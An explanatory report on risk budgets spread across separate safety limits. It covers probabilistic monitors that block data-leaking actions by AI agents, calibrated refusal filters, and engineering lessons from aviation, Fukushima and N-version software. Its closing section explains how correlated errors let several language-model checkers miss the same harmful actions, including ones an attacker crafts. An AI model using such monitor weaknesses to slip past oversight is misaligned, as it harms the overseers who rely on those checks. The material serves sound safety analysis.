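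The trees may also behave differently from the networks. Farooq and Iqbal prove that the networks' collision risk is at most the trees' risk plus the number of steps times the rate of disagreement. For five drones, this bound is 0.3% + 200 × 2.1%, or more than 420%, and they acknowledge that it is vacuous. Proving a limit of 1% this way would require the trees to disagree with the networks on at most one decision in about 29,000.

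Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes with each of five random seeds. The safety figures they compared were within 0.6 percentage points of the trees', while other properties differed by up to 4.4 points, perhaps because the trees and networks disagreed mostly in crowded areas and seldom when a collision was near. They also estimate that replacing the fitted probabilities with 99% confidence intervals would raise the verified collision risk for five drones from 0.3% to about 0.8%. All the results assume that drones start at random positions on a simple grid.

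The study also shows what separate limits can leave out. The five-drone team met all five of its safety limits:

| Safety failure | Verified probability | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | 0.3% | 1% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 5% |
| Two drones come too close | 2.8% | 5% |
| The team gets stuck | 0.8% | 2% |
| The team loses its communication links | 5.7% | 10% |

There is no joint limit. Every collision is also a case of two drones coming too close, so the union bound is the sum of the last four rows, 11.4%. Under the model, between 5.7% and 11.4% of runs therefore contain at least one safety failure, even though the team meets every individual limit.

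### Data leaks by software agents

Drone collisions on an open grid can reasonably be expected to seldom coincide, but the developer of a software agent may not know how its failures overlap. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Google and Google DeepMind, presents a monitor for this case. Before the agent takes an action, such as sending a file, the monitor calculates the highest possible probability that the action breaks a security rule, however the failures overlap. It blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

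In the main example, an agent prepares a document for an outside supplier from two files. A detector estimates a 90% chance that file A contains sensitive data and a 20% chance that file B does. The agent runs A through a redaction tool that fails 10% of the time, then merges the result with B and sends it. The document is sensitive if A was sensitive and the redaction failed, or if B was sensitive.

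If the files belong to different people, each owner is a party. The data from A leaks only if two things happen together, so its probability cannot exceed that of the less likely one, 10%. The data from B leaks with probability 20%. By the union bound, the chance that someone's data leaks is at most 30%, and the following distribution shows that it can be that high:

| Cases in 100 | File A | Redaction | File B | Leak |
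|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Sensitive | Fails | Clean | Yes |
| 20 | Sensitive | Works | Sensitive | Yes |
| 60 | Sensitive | Works | Clean | No |
| 10 | Clean | Works | Clean | No |

Under independence, A leaks with probability 9%, and the chance of any leak is 9% + 20% − 1.8% = 27.2%. If the company blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more, the worst-case monitor blocks the document but a monitor that assumes independence doesn't. The true risk could also be as low as 20%, for example if the redaction tool fails only on clean files.

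Assuming independence can be much further off. If the agent runs a redaction tool with a 10% failure rate twice on the same file, the chance that both attempts fail would be 1% if the failures were independent. But a tool that misses a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the real chance could still be 10%.

Judging each party separately can also be too permissive. In another example, a classifier gives one message a 45% chance of mentioning a confidential subject and another a 25% chance. Both pass a 50% threshold for each message, but the chance that at least one mentions the subject is 59% if the two are independent and could be as high as 70%.

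### Tracking pairs of facts

Solving the linear program with one unknown per scenario gives the exact worst case. The file example has three starting facts (A is sensitive, B is sensitive, the redaction fails) and three that follow from them. These six facts have 64 combinations of true and false, but the rules allow only eight. Each additional starting fact doubles the number of allowed combinations.

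Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace this with a semidefinite program, which keeps only the probability of each fact and the probability that each pair of facts is true together. With six facts there are 21 such numbers, and with 30 there are 465. The rules become simple equations. If C stands for "A is sensitive and the redaction fails", and D for "the merged document is sensitive", then

P(C) = P(A sensitive and redaction fails)

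P(D) = P(C) + P(B sensitive) − P(C and B sensitive)

Each equation uses at most two earlier facts. Two are always enough, because Solko-Breslin and colleagues prove that any policy in their rule language can be broken into steps with at most two inputs.

The numbers must also be consistent with one another. Checking this fully would require considering every scenario again, so the program only requires the matrix of single and pairwise probabilities to be positive semidefinite, which is a weaker condition. If we give each fact a positive or negative weight, we can add the weights of the true facts in each scenario to a constant and square the total. The average of this square depends only on the single and pairwise probabilities, and the condition requires it to be zero or more for every choice of weights and constant. Real probabilities always satisfy this because a square is never negative.

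Some impossible probabilities also satisfy the condition. For example, it allows three facts that each have probability 50%, with any two true together 12.5% of the time. But among any three true-or-false facts, at least two must have the same value, so the pairwise probability must be at least 16.7%. The semidefinite program therefore searches a larger set than the exact program, and its maximum is at least as high as the true worst case. The monitor may block a safe action, but it never underestimates the worst-case risk. Standard solvers find the maximum in time polynomial in the number of facts.

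The printed program leaves out the condition that the probability of two facts being true together cannot be negative or exceed the probability of either one. Adding this condition lowers the maximum for the file example from 49.8% to 30%, which is the exact answer. The program's accuracy in the tests suggests that the software includes some such condition.

A developer who knows more about the overlaps, for example that two facts are independent or tend to be true together, can add that information to the program. Products of two unknown probabilities would make the problem hard to solve, so the program replaces each product with linear upper and lower limits. This keeps the bound valid but can loosen it.

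### How the monitor performed

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the monitor on 197 recorded agent runs from Intercode, a set of command-line tasks, and 377 from ATBench, a collection of agent runs for safety testing. They generated the detector's probability ranges and the redaction failure rates at random. An action counted as risky if the exact program calculated a worst-case risk above the threshold. The tests therefore measure the monitor's agreement with the exact calculation, not how many real leaks it prevents.

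The table shows the results on Intercode for thresholds of 20%, 50% and 80%. Praline is an earlier tool that narrows down the worst case by repeated search.

| Method | Risky actions it blocked | Blocked actions that were risky |
|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite program | 100% | 100% |
| Praline | 100% | 97–98% |
| Simulation that assumes independence | 60–70% | 100% |
| Yes/no threshold for each fact | 70–94% | 97–100% |

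The semidefinite program took an average of 0.22 seconds per task on Intercode and 0.30 seconds on ATBench, while Praline took 1.0 and 7.2 seconds. Praline sometimes reached the 15-second time limit and fell back on a looser bound, which explains its unnecessary blocks. But on ATBench at the 80% threshold, 99.6% of Praline's blocks were justified, compared with 98.3% for the semidefinite program. In six tasks on leaks from cryptographic software, both were always right, but Praline took 0.33 seconds and the semidefinite program took 1.9.

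Independence only partly explains why the simulation missed many risky actions. The simulation also drew each uncertain probability at random from its range, although the worst case lies at the top of the range. In a later test on Intercode, Solko-Breslin and colleagues used the top of each range instead, and the simulation blocked 96%, 83% and 94% of the risky actions at the three thresholds.

That later test also included runs in which all the input files were known to be positively correlated, so sensitive data in one made it more likely in the others. This lowers the chance that at least one file is sensitive, so the simulation, which ignored the correlation, overestimated the risk. At the 20% threshold, only 61% of its blocks were justified, compared with 98% for the semidefinite program. Assuming independence can therefore underestimate the risk when the overlaps are unknown and overestimate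 it when failures are known to coincide.

The tests on the command-line and ATBench runs covered only problems with at most 12 starting facts and rules in total, because the exact program could not handle more. On long runs that merge many files, the worst-case bound can rise to 100% even if each risk is small, just as the union bound does with many parties. A better algorithm can't lower that worst case without information about how the risks overlap.

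The bound also depends on the failure rate the developer measures for each tool. Each measured rate has a confidence level, and by the union bound the chances of error add up across the tools. The method assumes that attackers cannot change these rates. Somebody also has to describe in advance how each command passes on sensitive data, which is difficult when agents write their own programs.

### Calibrating on held-out examples

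The drone and software studies need a probability for each failure. Conformal calibration instead uses examples with known answers to set a threshold, and makes no assumption about the form of their distribution. It works as follows:

1. Choose a score that is high when an example is unusual or difficult for the model.
2. Calculate the score for n examples that the developer did not use for training.
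3. For a 10% risk, set the threshold at the score with rank 0.9 × (n + 1), counting from the lowest and rounding up.

With 99 examples, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If a new example comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to the others, so it falls at or below the threshold with probability at least 90%. This 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, and the true probability for a particular set typically differs from it by about three percentage points. A guarantee with a separate confidence level 1 − β, as in the zero-failure test, limits the chance of drawing a set whose true probability is below the guaranteed level.

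If three constraints each need a score below a threshold, the developer can calibrate them separately at a 10% error rate each, but this guarantees only that all three hold at least 70% of the time. A Bonferroni split calibrates each at 3.33%, which raises the guarantee to 90%. Joint calibration also guarantees 90%, but without the union bound, by calibrating the largest of the three scores for each example at 10%.

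In *PASC*, Kotte (2026) compared these methods on a chain of three language models. The first finds names in a sentence, the second links each name to an entry in a knowledge base, and the third classifies it, for example as a person or an organisation. The result is useful only if all three stages work, so the stages are like parties under a joint guarantee. The table shows how often all three stayed within their thresholds on 500 news sentences, after calibration on 1,000 others.

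| Target | Separate calibration | Bonferroni split | Joint calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.8% | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| 80% | 65.7% | 88.7% | 76.6% |

Kotte presents joint calibration's 96.4% at the 90% target as the main result, because all three methods left the same average number of possible answers per stage, 1.083. But this does not show that joint calibration is less conservative. Its risk was only 3.6%, compared with 6.6% for the Bonferroni split, when 10% was permitted. By Kotte's theorem, the result should have been between 90% and 90.1%. Instead it was exactly 96.4% at both the 90% and 95% targets and in all five random splits of the data. This suggests that many sentences share the same largest score, in which case the theorem's upper limit does not apply.

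At the 80% target, joint calibration reached only 76.6%, likely because the test sentences were harder than the calibration sentences. When Kotte calibrated the first stage alone at 90%, it stayed within its threshold on only 86.0% of the test sentences. After Kotte mixed the two sets and split them again at random, that share averaged 90.2%, as the theory predicts.

The first stage's 86.0% is almost the same as the 86.5% for all three stages under separate calibration, so the other two stages hardly ever failed on their own. The union bound allows a failure rate of up to 30% here, but the measured rate was 13.5%, mostly because nearly all the failures came from the first stage.

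The expected advantage of joint calibration appears with fewer examples. With 200 calibration sentences and a 90% target, the Bonferroni split kept all stages within their thresholds 96.4% of the time but left 1.27 possible answers on average, while joint calibration did so 93.4% of the time and left 1.12. The Bonferroni split sets each threshold at the 195th of 200 scores, so the threshold depends on a few extreme sentences, while joint calibration uses the 181st. With 500 sentences, the averages were nearly equal, at 1.14 for the Bonferroni split and 1.12 for joint calibration.

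Kotte's scores measure how confident each model is in its own answer, so the percentages do not show how often the chain gives correct results. A common threshold also requires scores on comparable scales. Otherwise, the stage with the highest typical scores determines the threshold for all of them. Like any joint guarantee, this one allows a single stage to use the whole 10%.

### Filters in order of priority

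In some systems the developer can arrange the constraints so that the union bound is tight. In *MultiRisk*, Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2026) consider a language model whose answers pass through several filters in a fixed order. The first filter whose score exceeds its threshold determines the outcome, such as a refusal to answer, and the later filters have no effect. For each filter, the developer sets a limit on the average loss from its interventions.

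Suppose a filter for violent content may refuse 5% of answers and a filter for private information another 3%. Out of 1,000 answers, the first filter refuses the 50 with the highest violence scores, and the second refuses 30 of the remaining 950. "Filter 1 acts first" and "filter 2 acts first" are mutually exclusive events, so their probabilities add up to exactly 8%, even if violent answers often contain private information as well.

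The order also makes the thresholds easy to set. The developer lowers the first threshold until the first filter reaches its limit, then does the same for the second using only the answers that passed the first, and so on. The later thresholds could be slightly wrong because the developer estimates the earlier ones from the same examples. MultiRisk adds a small margin to correct for this, and Joshi and colleagues prove that the average cost of each filter then stays within its limit. Under further conditions, the unused part of each limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of examples n grows.

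The experiments compare this with Learn then Test, a general method that tests many combinations of thresholds and uses the union bound to divide the allowed chance of error among the tests. With 20 candidate values for each of three thresholds, there would be 8,000 combinations. If the allowed chance of any error is 5%, each test must then leave a margin of about 4.4 standard errors, instead of the 1.6 needed for a single test.

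The experiment used 500 prompts for calibration and 500 for testing. A seven-billion-parameter language model answered them, and the system replaced an answer with a refusal if any of three scores was too high. Two scores measured different kinds of harmful content, and the third measured how uncertain the model was about its own words. A separate model rated how helpful the answers were. MultiRisk achieved a lower loss than three versions of Learn then Test across a wide range of limits, averaged over ten random splits, and the loss from refusals came close to each limit.

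Learn then Test gives a stronger guarantee, that the limits hold with a stated probability for the particular calibration set, and this accounts for some of its extra cost. The limits in MultiRisk apply to the cost of refusals, not to the harm in answers that pass all the filters, so they give no guarantee to a person harmed by such an answer.

### Separate limits for groups of questions

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to giving each party its own guarantee. Its system lets a language model decline a question when it is uncertain. The aim is for at most 10% of the answers the model gives in each group of questions to be wrong. The groups form a hierarchy. The system tries the threshold for the most specific group first and, if the model is too uncertain to pass, the threshold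 for the next larger group.

On ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions, there are five groups: all questions, science questions, and the easy, medium and hard ones among them. Salem and colleagues want all five limits to hold at once with 95% confidence, so they allow each group's test a 1% chance of error instead of 5%. This splits the confidence, while each group keeps its full 10% risk limit. The results for Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, were:

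| Method | Questions answered | Wrong answers among those given |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 12.6% |
| One threshold for all questions | 84.9% | 7.0% |
| Group thresholds, confidence not split | 58.4% | 2.6% |
| Group thresholds, confidence split five ways | 47.8% | 1.8% |

With the split, the model answered almost a fifth fewer questions. In the zero-failure test, splitting the confidence 20 ways took only 43% more runs, but here the number of questions is fixed. Half of them are used for calibration, about 195 for each level of difficulty. If the model answers all 195, the test allows up to 12 wrong answers at a 5% chance of error, but only nine at 1%. The system must therefore choose a stricter threshold, and the model declines more questions.

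The split is also more cautious than necessary because the groups overlap. ARC has only one subject, so the groups "all questions" and "science questions" are identical, and each difficulty level is part of both. An unlucky calibration sample is therefore likely to affect several tests together. Salem and colleagues acknowledge that the union bound does not account for this, and mention procedures that could recover some of the loss.

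They describe the effect of the correction as negligible with so few groups, which may be true of how often the system exceeds its limits but not of how many questions it answers. The error rate without the split was 2.6%, already far below 10%. But without the split there is no proof that all five limits hold at once, and one group's error rate could be high even if the average is low.

The larger loss, from 84.9% to 58.4%, comes from a different correction. Salem and colleagues calibrate a larger group's threshold only on the questions that more specific thresholds left unanswered, because the threshold applies only to those questions and they are harder than average.

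The group limits protect against changes in the mix of questions. A single threshold exceeded the 10% limit in 11% of 500 random trials, more than the intended 5%, and in up to 47% of trials when the mix of easy and hard questions changed. With group thresholds, Qwen3-4B never exceeded the limit in the 500 trials with an unchanged mix, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.6%. The results were worse for other models and questions. Gemma-3-4B answered only 8.4% of the questions under the group limits, compared with 29.4% under a single threshold. On a harder set of questions, the models mostly declined to answer anything, and one that did answer exceeded the limit by 1.4 percentage points in its worst group.

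Salem and colleagues define difficulty by the model's own uncertainty, the same score used to decide whether it answers. This makes the groups different from real parties, whose membership would not depend on the model. When the researchers defined difficulty with another model's score, a single threshold still failed after the mix of groups changed.

### When adding the risks is too cautious

In four of the studies, the union bound adds up probabilities of failure or intervention, and the size of the gap depends on how these events overlap:

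| System | What the bound adds up | Sum | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven drones | 21 pairwise collision risks | 0.41% | 0.38% in simulation |
| File sharing | Leaks from two files | 30% | 30% at worst, 27.2% if independent |
| Three language models in a chain | Three 10% limits | 30% | 13.5% in tests |
| Filters in a fixed order | Refusals by each filter | 8% in the example | 8% |

The results agree with the theory that the sum of the individual failure probabilities is accurate when two failures rarely happen together. Small probabilities make this likely but do not ensure it. They also do not ensure that the limit is met, since ten drones could exceed a 1% limit even with a better bound.

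The bound is loose for a different reason in each study. In the chain of language models, two stages hardly ever fail on their own, so the developer can give most of the allowed risk to the first stage. For correlated files, reallocating the risk does not help, and the monitor needs information about the correlation. For the groups of science questions, the loss comes from the confidence level. That loss would shrink with more calibration questions, even without more information about how the groups' errors overlap.

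## What certified systems show about separate limits and dependent failures

Aviation regulators divided a risk budget among the ways an aircraft can fail long before anyone divided one among drones or software filters. Their record covers decades of service, which the 2026 experiments lack. Nuclear plants and redundant software show what happens when failures that engineers count separately share a cause.

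### One in a billion per flight hour

Designers of large aircraft must show that each catastrophic failure condition has a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. Such a condition, for example the loss of all flight controls, normally destroys the aircraft and kills many of the people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traces the number back to Concorde. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), British regulators in the 1960s reasoned in four steps:

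1. A severe accident happens about once in a million flight hours.
2. Failures of the aircraft's systems cause roughly 10% of these accidents, so the systems together should cause no more than one in ten million hours.
3. An aircraft has at most 100 system failure conditions that could be catastrophic.
4. An equal share of the total for each condition is one in a billion hours.

This is the union bound with an equal split, so the total probability is at most one in ten million however the conditions overlap. Because the conditions are so rare, the sum should also be very close to the true probability that at least one occurs, unless some of them share a cause.

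The regulators wanted the joint limit, but they judged it impractical to analyse every hazard and add up the results, so they assumed there were 100 conditions. The European guidance, as repeated by the aviation training company Sassofia (2024), describes that number as arbitrary.

The separate limits became the rule, and the total did not. In EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires any catastrophic failure condition to be extremely improbable, with no limit on the sum. The FAA adds that its numbers are not goals for the accident rate. So nothing in the arithmetic adjusts when an aircraft has more than 100 conditions:

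| Catastrophic conditions, each at its limit | Highest total per flight hour | Expected accidents in 100 million flight hours, at most | Limit per condition that would restore the original total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 10 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 300 | 1 in 3.3 million | 30 | 1 in 3 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 100 | 1 in 10 billion |

With 1,000 conditions, system failures alone could reach the accident rate that the British regulators had assumed for all causes together. The FAA's tolerance also raises the possible total, though by less. The agency accepts a calculated probability up to three times the limit as "on the order of" one in a billion, so 100 conditions could add up to three in ten million.

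Separate limits can also be too strict in total. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that EASA plans to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to some electric air taxis. If such an aircraft had only 20 catastrophic conditions, their combined probability could not exceed one in 50 million, which is five times stricter than the Concorde target.

The FAA has kept the numbers because aircraft certified under them have been acceptably safe in service. This record is good evidence for the whole method, which combines the numbers with design rules and engineering judgement. It is much weaker evidence that there are about 100 conditions, since the total risk would also stay low with more conditions if most were far below their limits. The count may well have changed, because the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that revised these requirements, describes modern aircraft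 systems as much more integrated than those of 1970, when the FAA first set its criteria.

A developer who promises each party a fixed limit makes the same choice as the aviation regulators. If the policy starts with 20 parties, each with a limit of 0.05%, the joint limit is 1%. If another 80 parties join on the same terms, every certificate still holds, but the joint limit rises to 5%. To keep it at 1%, the developer has to renegotiate the first 20 agreements or state in advance how many parties the policy may serve.

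The comparison is limited because the 100 conditions are different ways the same passengers could be killed, not 100 separate parties. A passenger cares about the chance that at least one condition occurs, so a joint limit over the conditions is an individual limit for the passenger. Passengers also have no reason to care how the risk is divided among the conditions, whereas parties have reason to object to an unequal split.

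### Why a small probability is not enough

Both the FAA and EASA require that no single failure can cause a catastrophic condition, whatever its calculated probability. The FAA also counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so certification does not rest on multiplying small probabilities. The FAA's list of common causes includes a lost power supply, maintenance errors and a faulty sensor that feeds several systems.

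If AI regulators adopted this rule, 20 certificates that depend on one demand forecast would count as one safeguard. The developer would have to prove that certificates are independent, rather than the regulator having to find the shared fault.

The regulators are also wary of latent failures, which are faults that nobody notices until something else goes wrong, such as a stuck backup valve. The FAA illustrates the rule with a design in which seven combinations of faults can cause the same catastrophic condition. Their probabilities add up to about 2.2 in a billion per flight, or about 0.9 in a billion per hour for a 2.5-hour flight, which meets the limit.

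The design's total risk is low enough, but it still breaks the FAA's limits because too much of that risk depends on a fault that the crew cannot see. One hidden fault is present on 0.4% of flights, and the FAA allows 0.1%. Another is rarer, but once it is present, either of two further faults would be catastrophic. Those two faults have a combined rate of three per 100,000 hours, and the FAA allows about one.

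This second check would be useful for a policy that serves many parties. In the earlier example with a 2% chance that the world model is wrong, each party's risk was about 1%, but it rose to 48% if another party had failed. A limit on that conditional risk would reveal the shared cause, which can't be seen from the separate 1% limits.

Overlap can also change how serious a failure is. The FAA warns that conditions which are minor or major on their own can be catastrophic in combination. On the grid, the hospital might cope with losing power, or with losing water when the pumping station is down, but not with both. Neither party's constraint would cover this combined harm, so the developer would need another constraint for it.

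However, much of the confidence in aviation safety concerns parts that wear out or break at measured rates. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. For mistakes in requirements and design, it relies on development assurance, a disciplined process of specifying, reviewing and testing, because nobody can test every state of a complex system. A learned policy's bad decisions usually result from how its developer trained it, not from a broken part, which makes them closer to design mistakes. The one-in-a-billion figure therefore gives little evidence on whether anyone could establish a similar figure for an AI policy.

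### Three reactors and one tsunami

Nuclear regulators have usually set limits for each reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for example, uses a benchmark of one core damage accident in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. If six reactors at a site each just meet this benchmark, the site could have such an accident once in 10,000 years if accidents always happen at all six together, or once in about 1,700 years if they never happen at more than one at once. The benchmark allows both cases, and it sets no stricter limit for accidents at several reactors at once.

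The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had six reactors, and three were running when an earthquake cut off outside power on 11 March 2011. The tsunami that followed flooded the emergency generators and the electrical equipment that distributed their power. The cores of units 1, 2 and 3 melted within days, which is three accidents if counted by reactor and one if counted by site.

Hydrogen from unit 3 reached the building of unit 4 through shared ducts and exploded there, although unit 4 had no fuel in its reactor. One air-cooled generator at unit 6 survived, and the operators used it to cool unit 5 as well. An analysis that takes one reactor at a time and assumes that its neighbours are working normally misses both the damage that shared equipment can spread and the damage it can limit.

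Later in 2011 the NRC's commissioners told their staff to analyse the risk of a whole site with more than one reactor, including its stored fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published a technical approach to multi-unit assessment in 2019. Such assessments separate the frequency of damage to at least one reactor from the frequency of damage to several. Suppose a site has two reactors, each with an accident once in 10,000 years on average, and a fifth of each reactor's accidents involve both. Counting the shared accidents only once, the site has an accident 1.8 times in 10,000 years, so the union bound of 2 is 11% too high. Accidents to both reactors happen once in 50,000 years. That is 2,000 times as often as if the reactors were independent, when accidents to both in the same year would happen once in 100 million years.

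The lesson for AI policies is to count accidents that harm several parties as well as those that harm each one. The reactor accident frequencies are less transferable. Most sites have a handful of reactors, and engineers can inspect the shared pipes, cables and flood barriers one by one. A general-purpose AI policy may have millions of users linked only by how it responds to an unusual situation, and nobody can inspect that link in the same way.

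### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a simple way to include shared causes in a calculation. Karl Fleming, an American nuclear engineer, introduced the beta-factor model in the 1970s. It divides each component's failure probability p into two parts. A share β comes from causes that disable all the similar components together, and the rest comes from independent causes:

P(all n components fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

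Suppose a pump fails to start 1% of the time and β is 10%. The shared part is then 0.1% and the independent part is 0.9%. Two pumps both fail with probability 0.1% + 0.9%², or about 0.108%. If their failures were fully independent, the probability would be 0.01%. A third pump hardly helps, because it doesn't reduce the shared 0.1%.

The same numbers can describe 20 parties that each face a 1% risk:

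| Event | Independent | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Two pumps both fail | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| Three pumps all fail | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| At least one of 20 parties is harmed | 18.2% | 16.6% |
| All 20 parties are harmed | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 0.1% |

Shared causes of failure weaken redundant safeguards, which protect people as long as one of them works. But they slightly lower the chance that at least one party's guarantee fails, which is the risk a joint guarantee limits. A β of 10% therefore barely changes the joint limit, but it accounts for almost all of the chance of a mass failure.

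An engineer who is unsure about two pumps picks a high β, because that overstates the chance that both fail. A developer who borrowed that value to argue that the parties' failures overlap could understate the chance that at least one party is harmed. With β at 50%, the calculated chance for 20 parties falls to 10%. If the true β is 10%, this understates the risk by two fifths. The developer needs the lowest plausible β to reduce a joint bound and the highest to assess a mass failure.

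The model also assumes that every shared cause disables all the components, but at Fukushima one generator survived. More detailed versions give separate probabilities to causes that disable two, three or more components. These need more data, and the lack of data is the main obstacle for AI. Plant operators can estimate β from decades of records on similar pumps and valves. A developer who retrains a policy every few months has no comparable record, and data from the old version may not apply to the new one.

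### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software does not wear out, so copies of the same program fail on the same inputs. N-version programming tries to avoid this by having separate teams write programs from one specification and taking the majority output. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978. With three versions, the majority output is correct if at least two versions are correct. If each version independently fails on 0.1% of inputs, the majority fails on only 0.0003%.

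*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities worked separately from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million randomly generated inputs.

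The versions were individually very reliable, but more than one failed on 1,255 of the inputs, far more than independent failures would produce. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level. They limited this conclusion to the problem they had used.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misstated what they did. They had tested only the assumption that versions fail independently, and had not tried to show that the technique is worthless. This distinction matters because voting among versions can help even when their failures are correlated.

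For example, suppose 99% of inputs are easy and every version handles them correctly. On the other 1%, each version independently has a 10% chance of failing. Each version then fails on 0.1% of all inputs, as before, but a two-out-of-three vote fails on 0.028%. That rate is nearly four times lower than a single version's, but more than 90 times higher than the rate calculated by assuming that failures are independent across all inputs. The versions fail together this often only because the same inputs are hard for all of them, even though no programmer copied another.

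In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, a later study, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the teams worked would do little to reduce correlated failures. Giving each verifier on the grid a different office and programming language would probably not help much either if they all find the same cold evening hard to predict.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot show that two software versions fail independently at the reliability levels aviation requires. Showing a failure rate of one in a billion hours at 99% confidence takes about 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or some 525,000 years on one machine. Testing the versions separately is much quicker, but it doesn't measure how often they fail together. Measuring that requires running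 them together for as long as it would take to test the combined system directly.

A student experiment from the 1980s puts the burden on anyone who multiplies the error rates of separately built systems to prove that their failures are independent. The experiment used one small program, so its results can't be used to estimate how strongly failures are correlated in other programs, including today's software.

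### Language models that check each other

That burden matters more now that language models make it easy to produce extra versions of a program. The Shape of Code notes that people have begun generating many programs from one specification. Developers also use one language model to check another's work, often hoping that different models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so models choosing at random among the wrong ones would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different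 companies.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A model used as a checker is therefore likely to be least useful on the mistakes it would have made itself.

The 60% figure counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a β. A safety check usually has two possible answers, safe or unsafe, so two checkers that are both wrong always agree. The developer needs the probability that the second checker misses a harmful action, given that the first has missed it.

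Suppose three language models check each action, any one of them can block it, and each misses 5% of harmful actions. If the misses were independent, all three would miss 0.0125% of harmful actions. If half of each model's misses come from a shared cause, all three miss about 2.5%, 200 times as many. Adding a fourth or fifth model that shares this cause would barely lower the rate.

Overlap this large is easy to detect. A developer with 1,000 known harmful actions would expect all three models to miss about 25 of them in the correlated case and probably none in the independent one. A test this size could support a claimed miss rate of one in a hundred, but not one in a billion. The examples should also include actions that an attacker designs to fool all three models.

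A safeguard that works differently may help more than another model. On the grid, a relay can start the hospital's generator when the voltage drops. The relay uses neither the demand forecast nor the controller's explanation, so errors in them can't affect it. Engineers would still have to look for other shared causes of failure. The generators at Fukushima didn't depend on the outside power supply, but they stood where the same tsunami could reach them.
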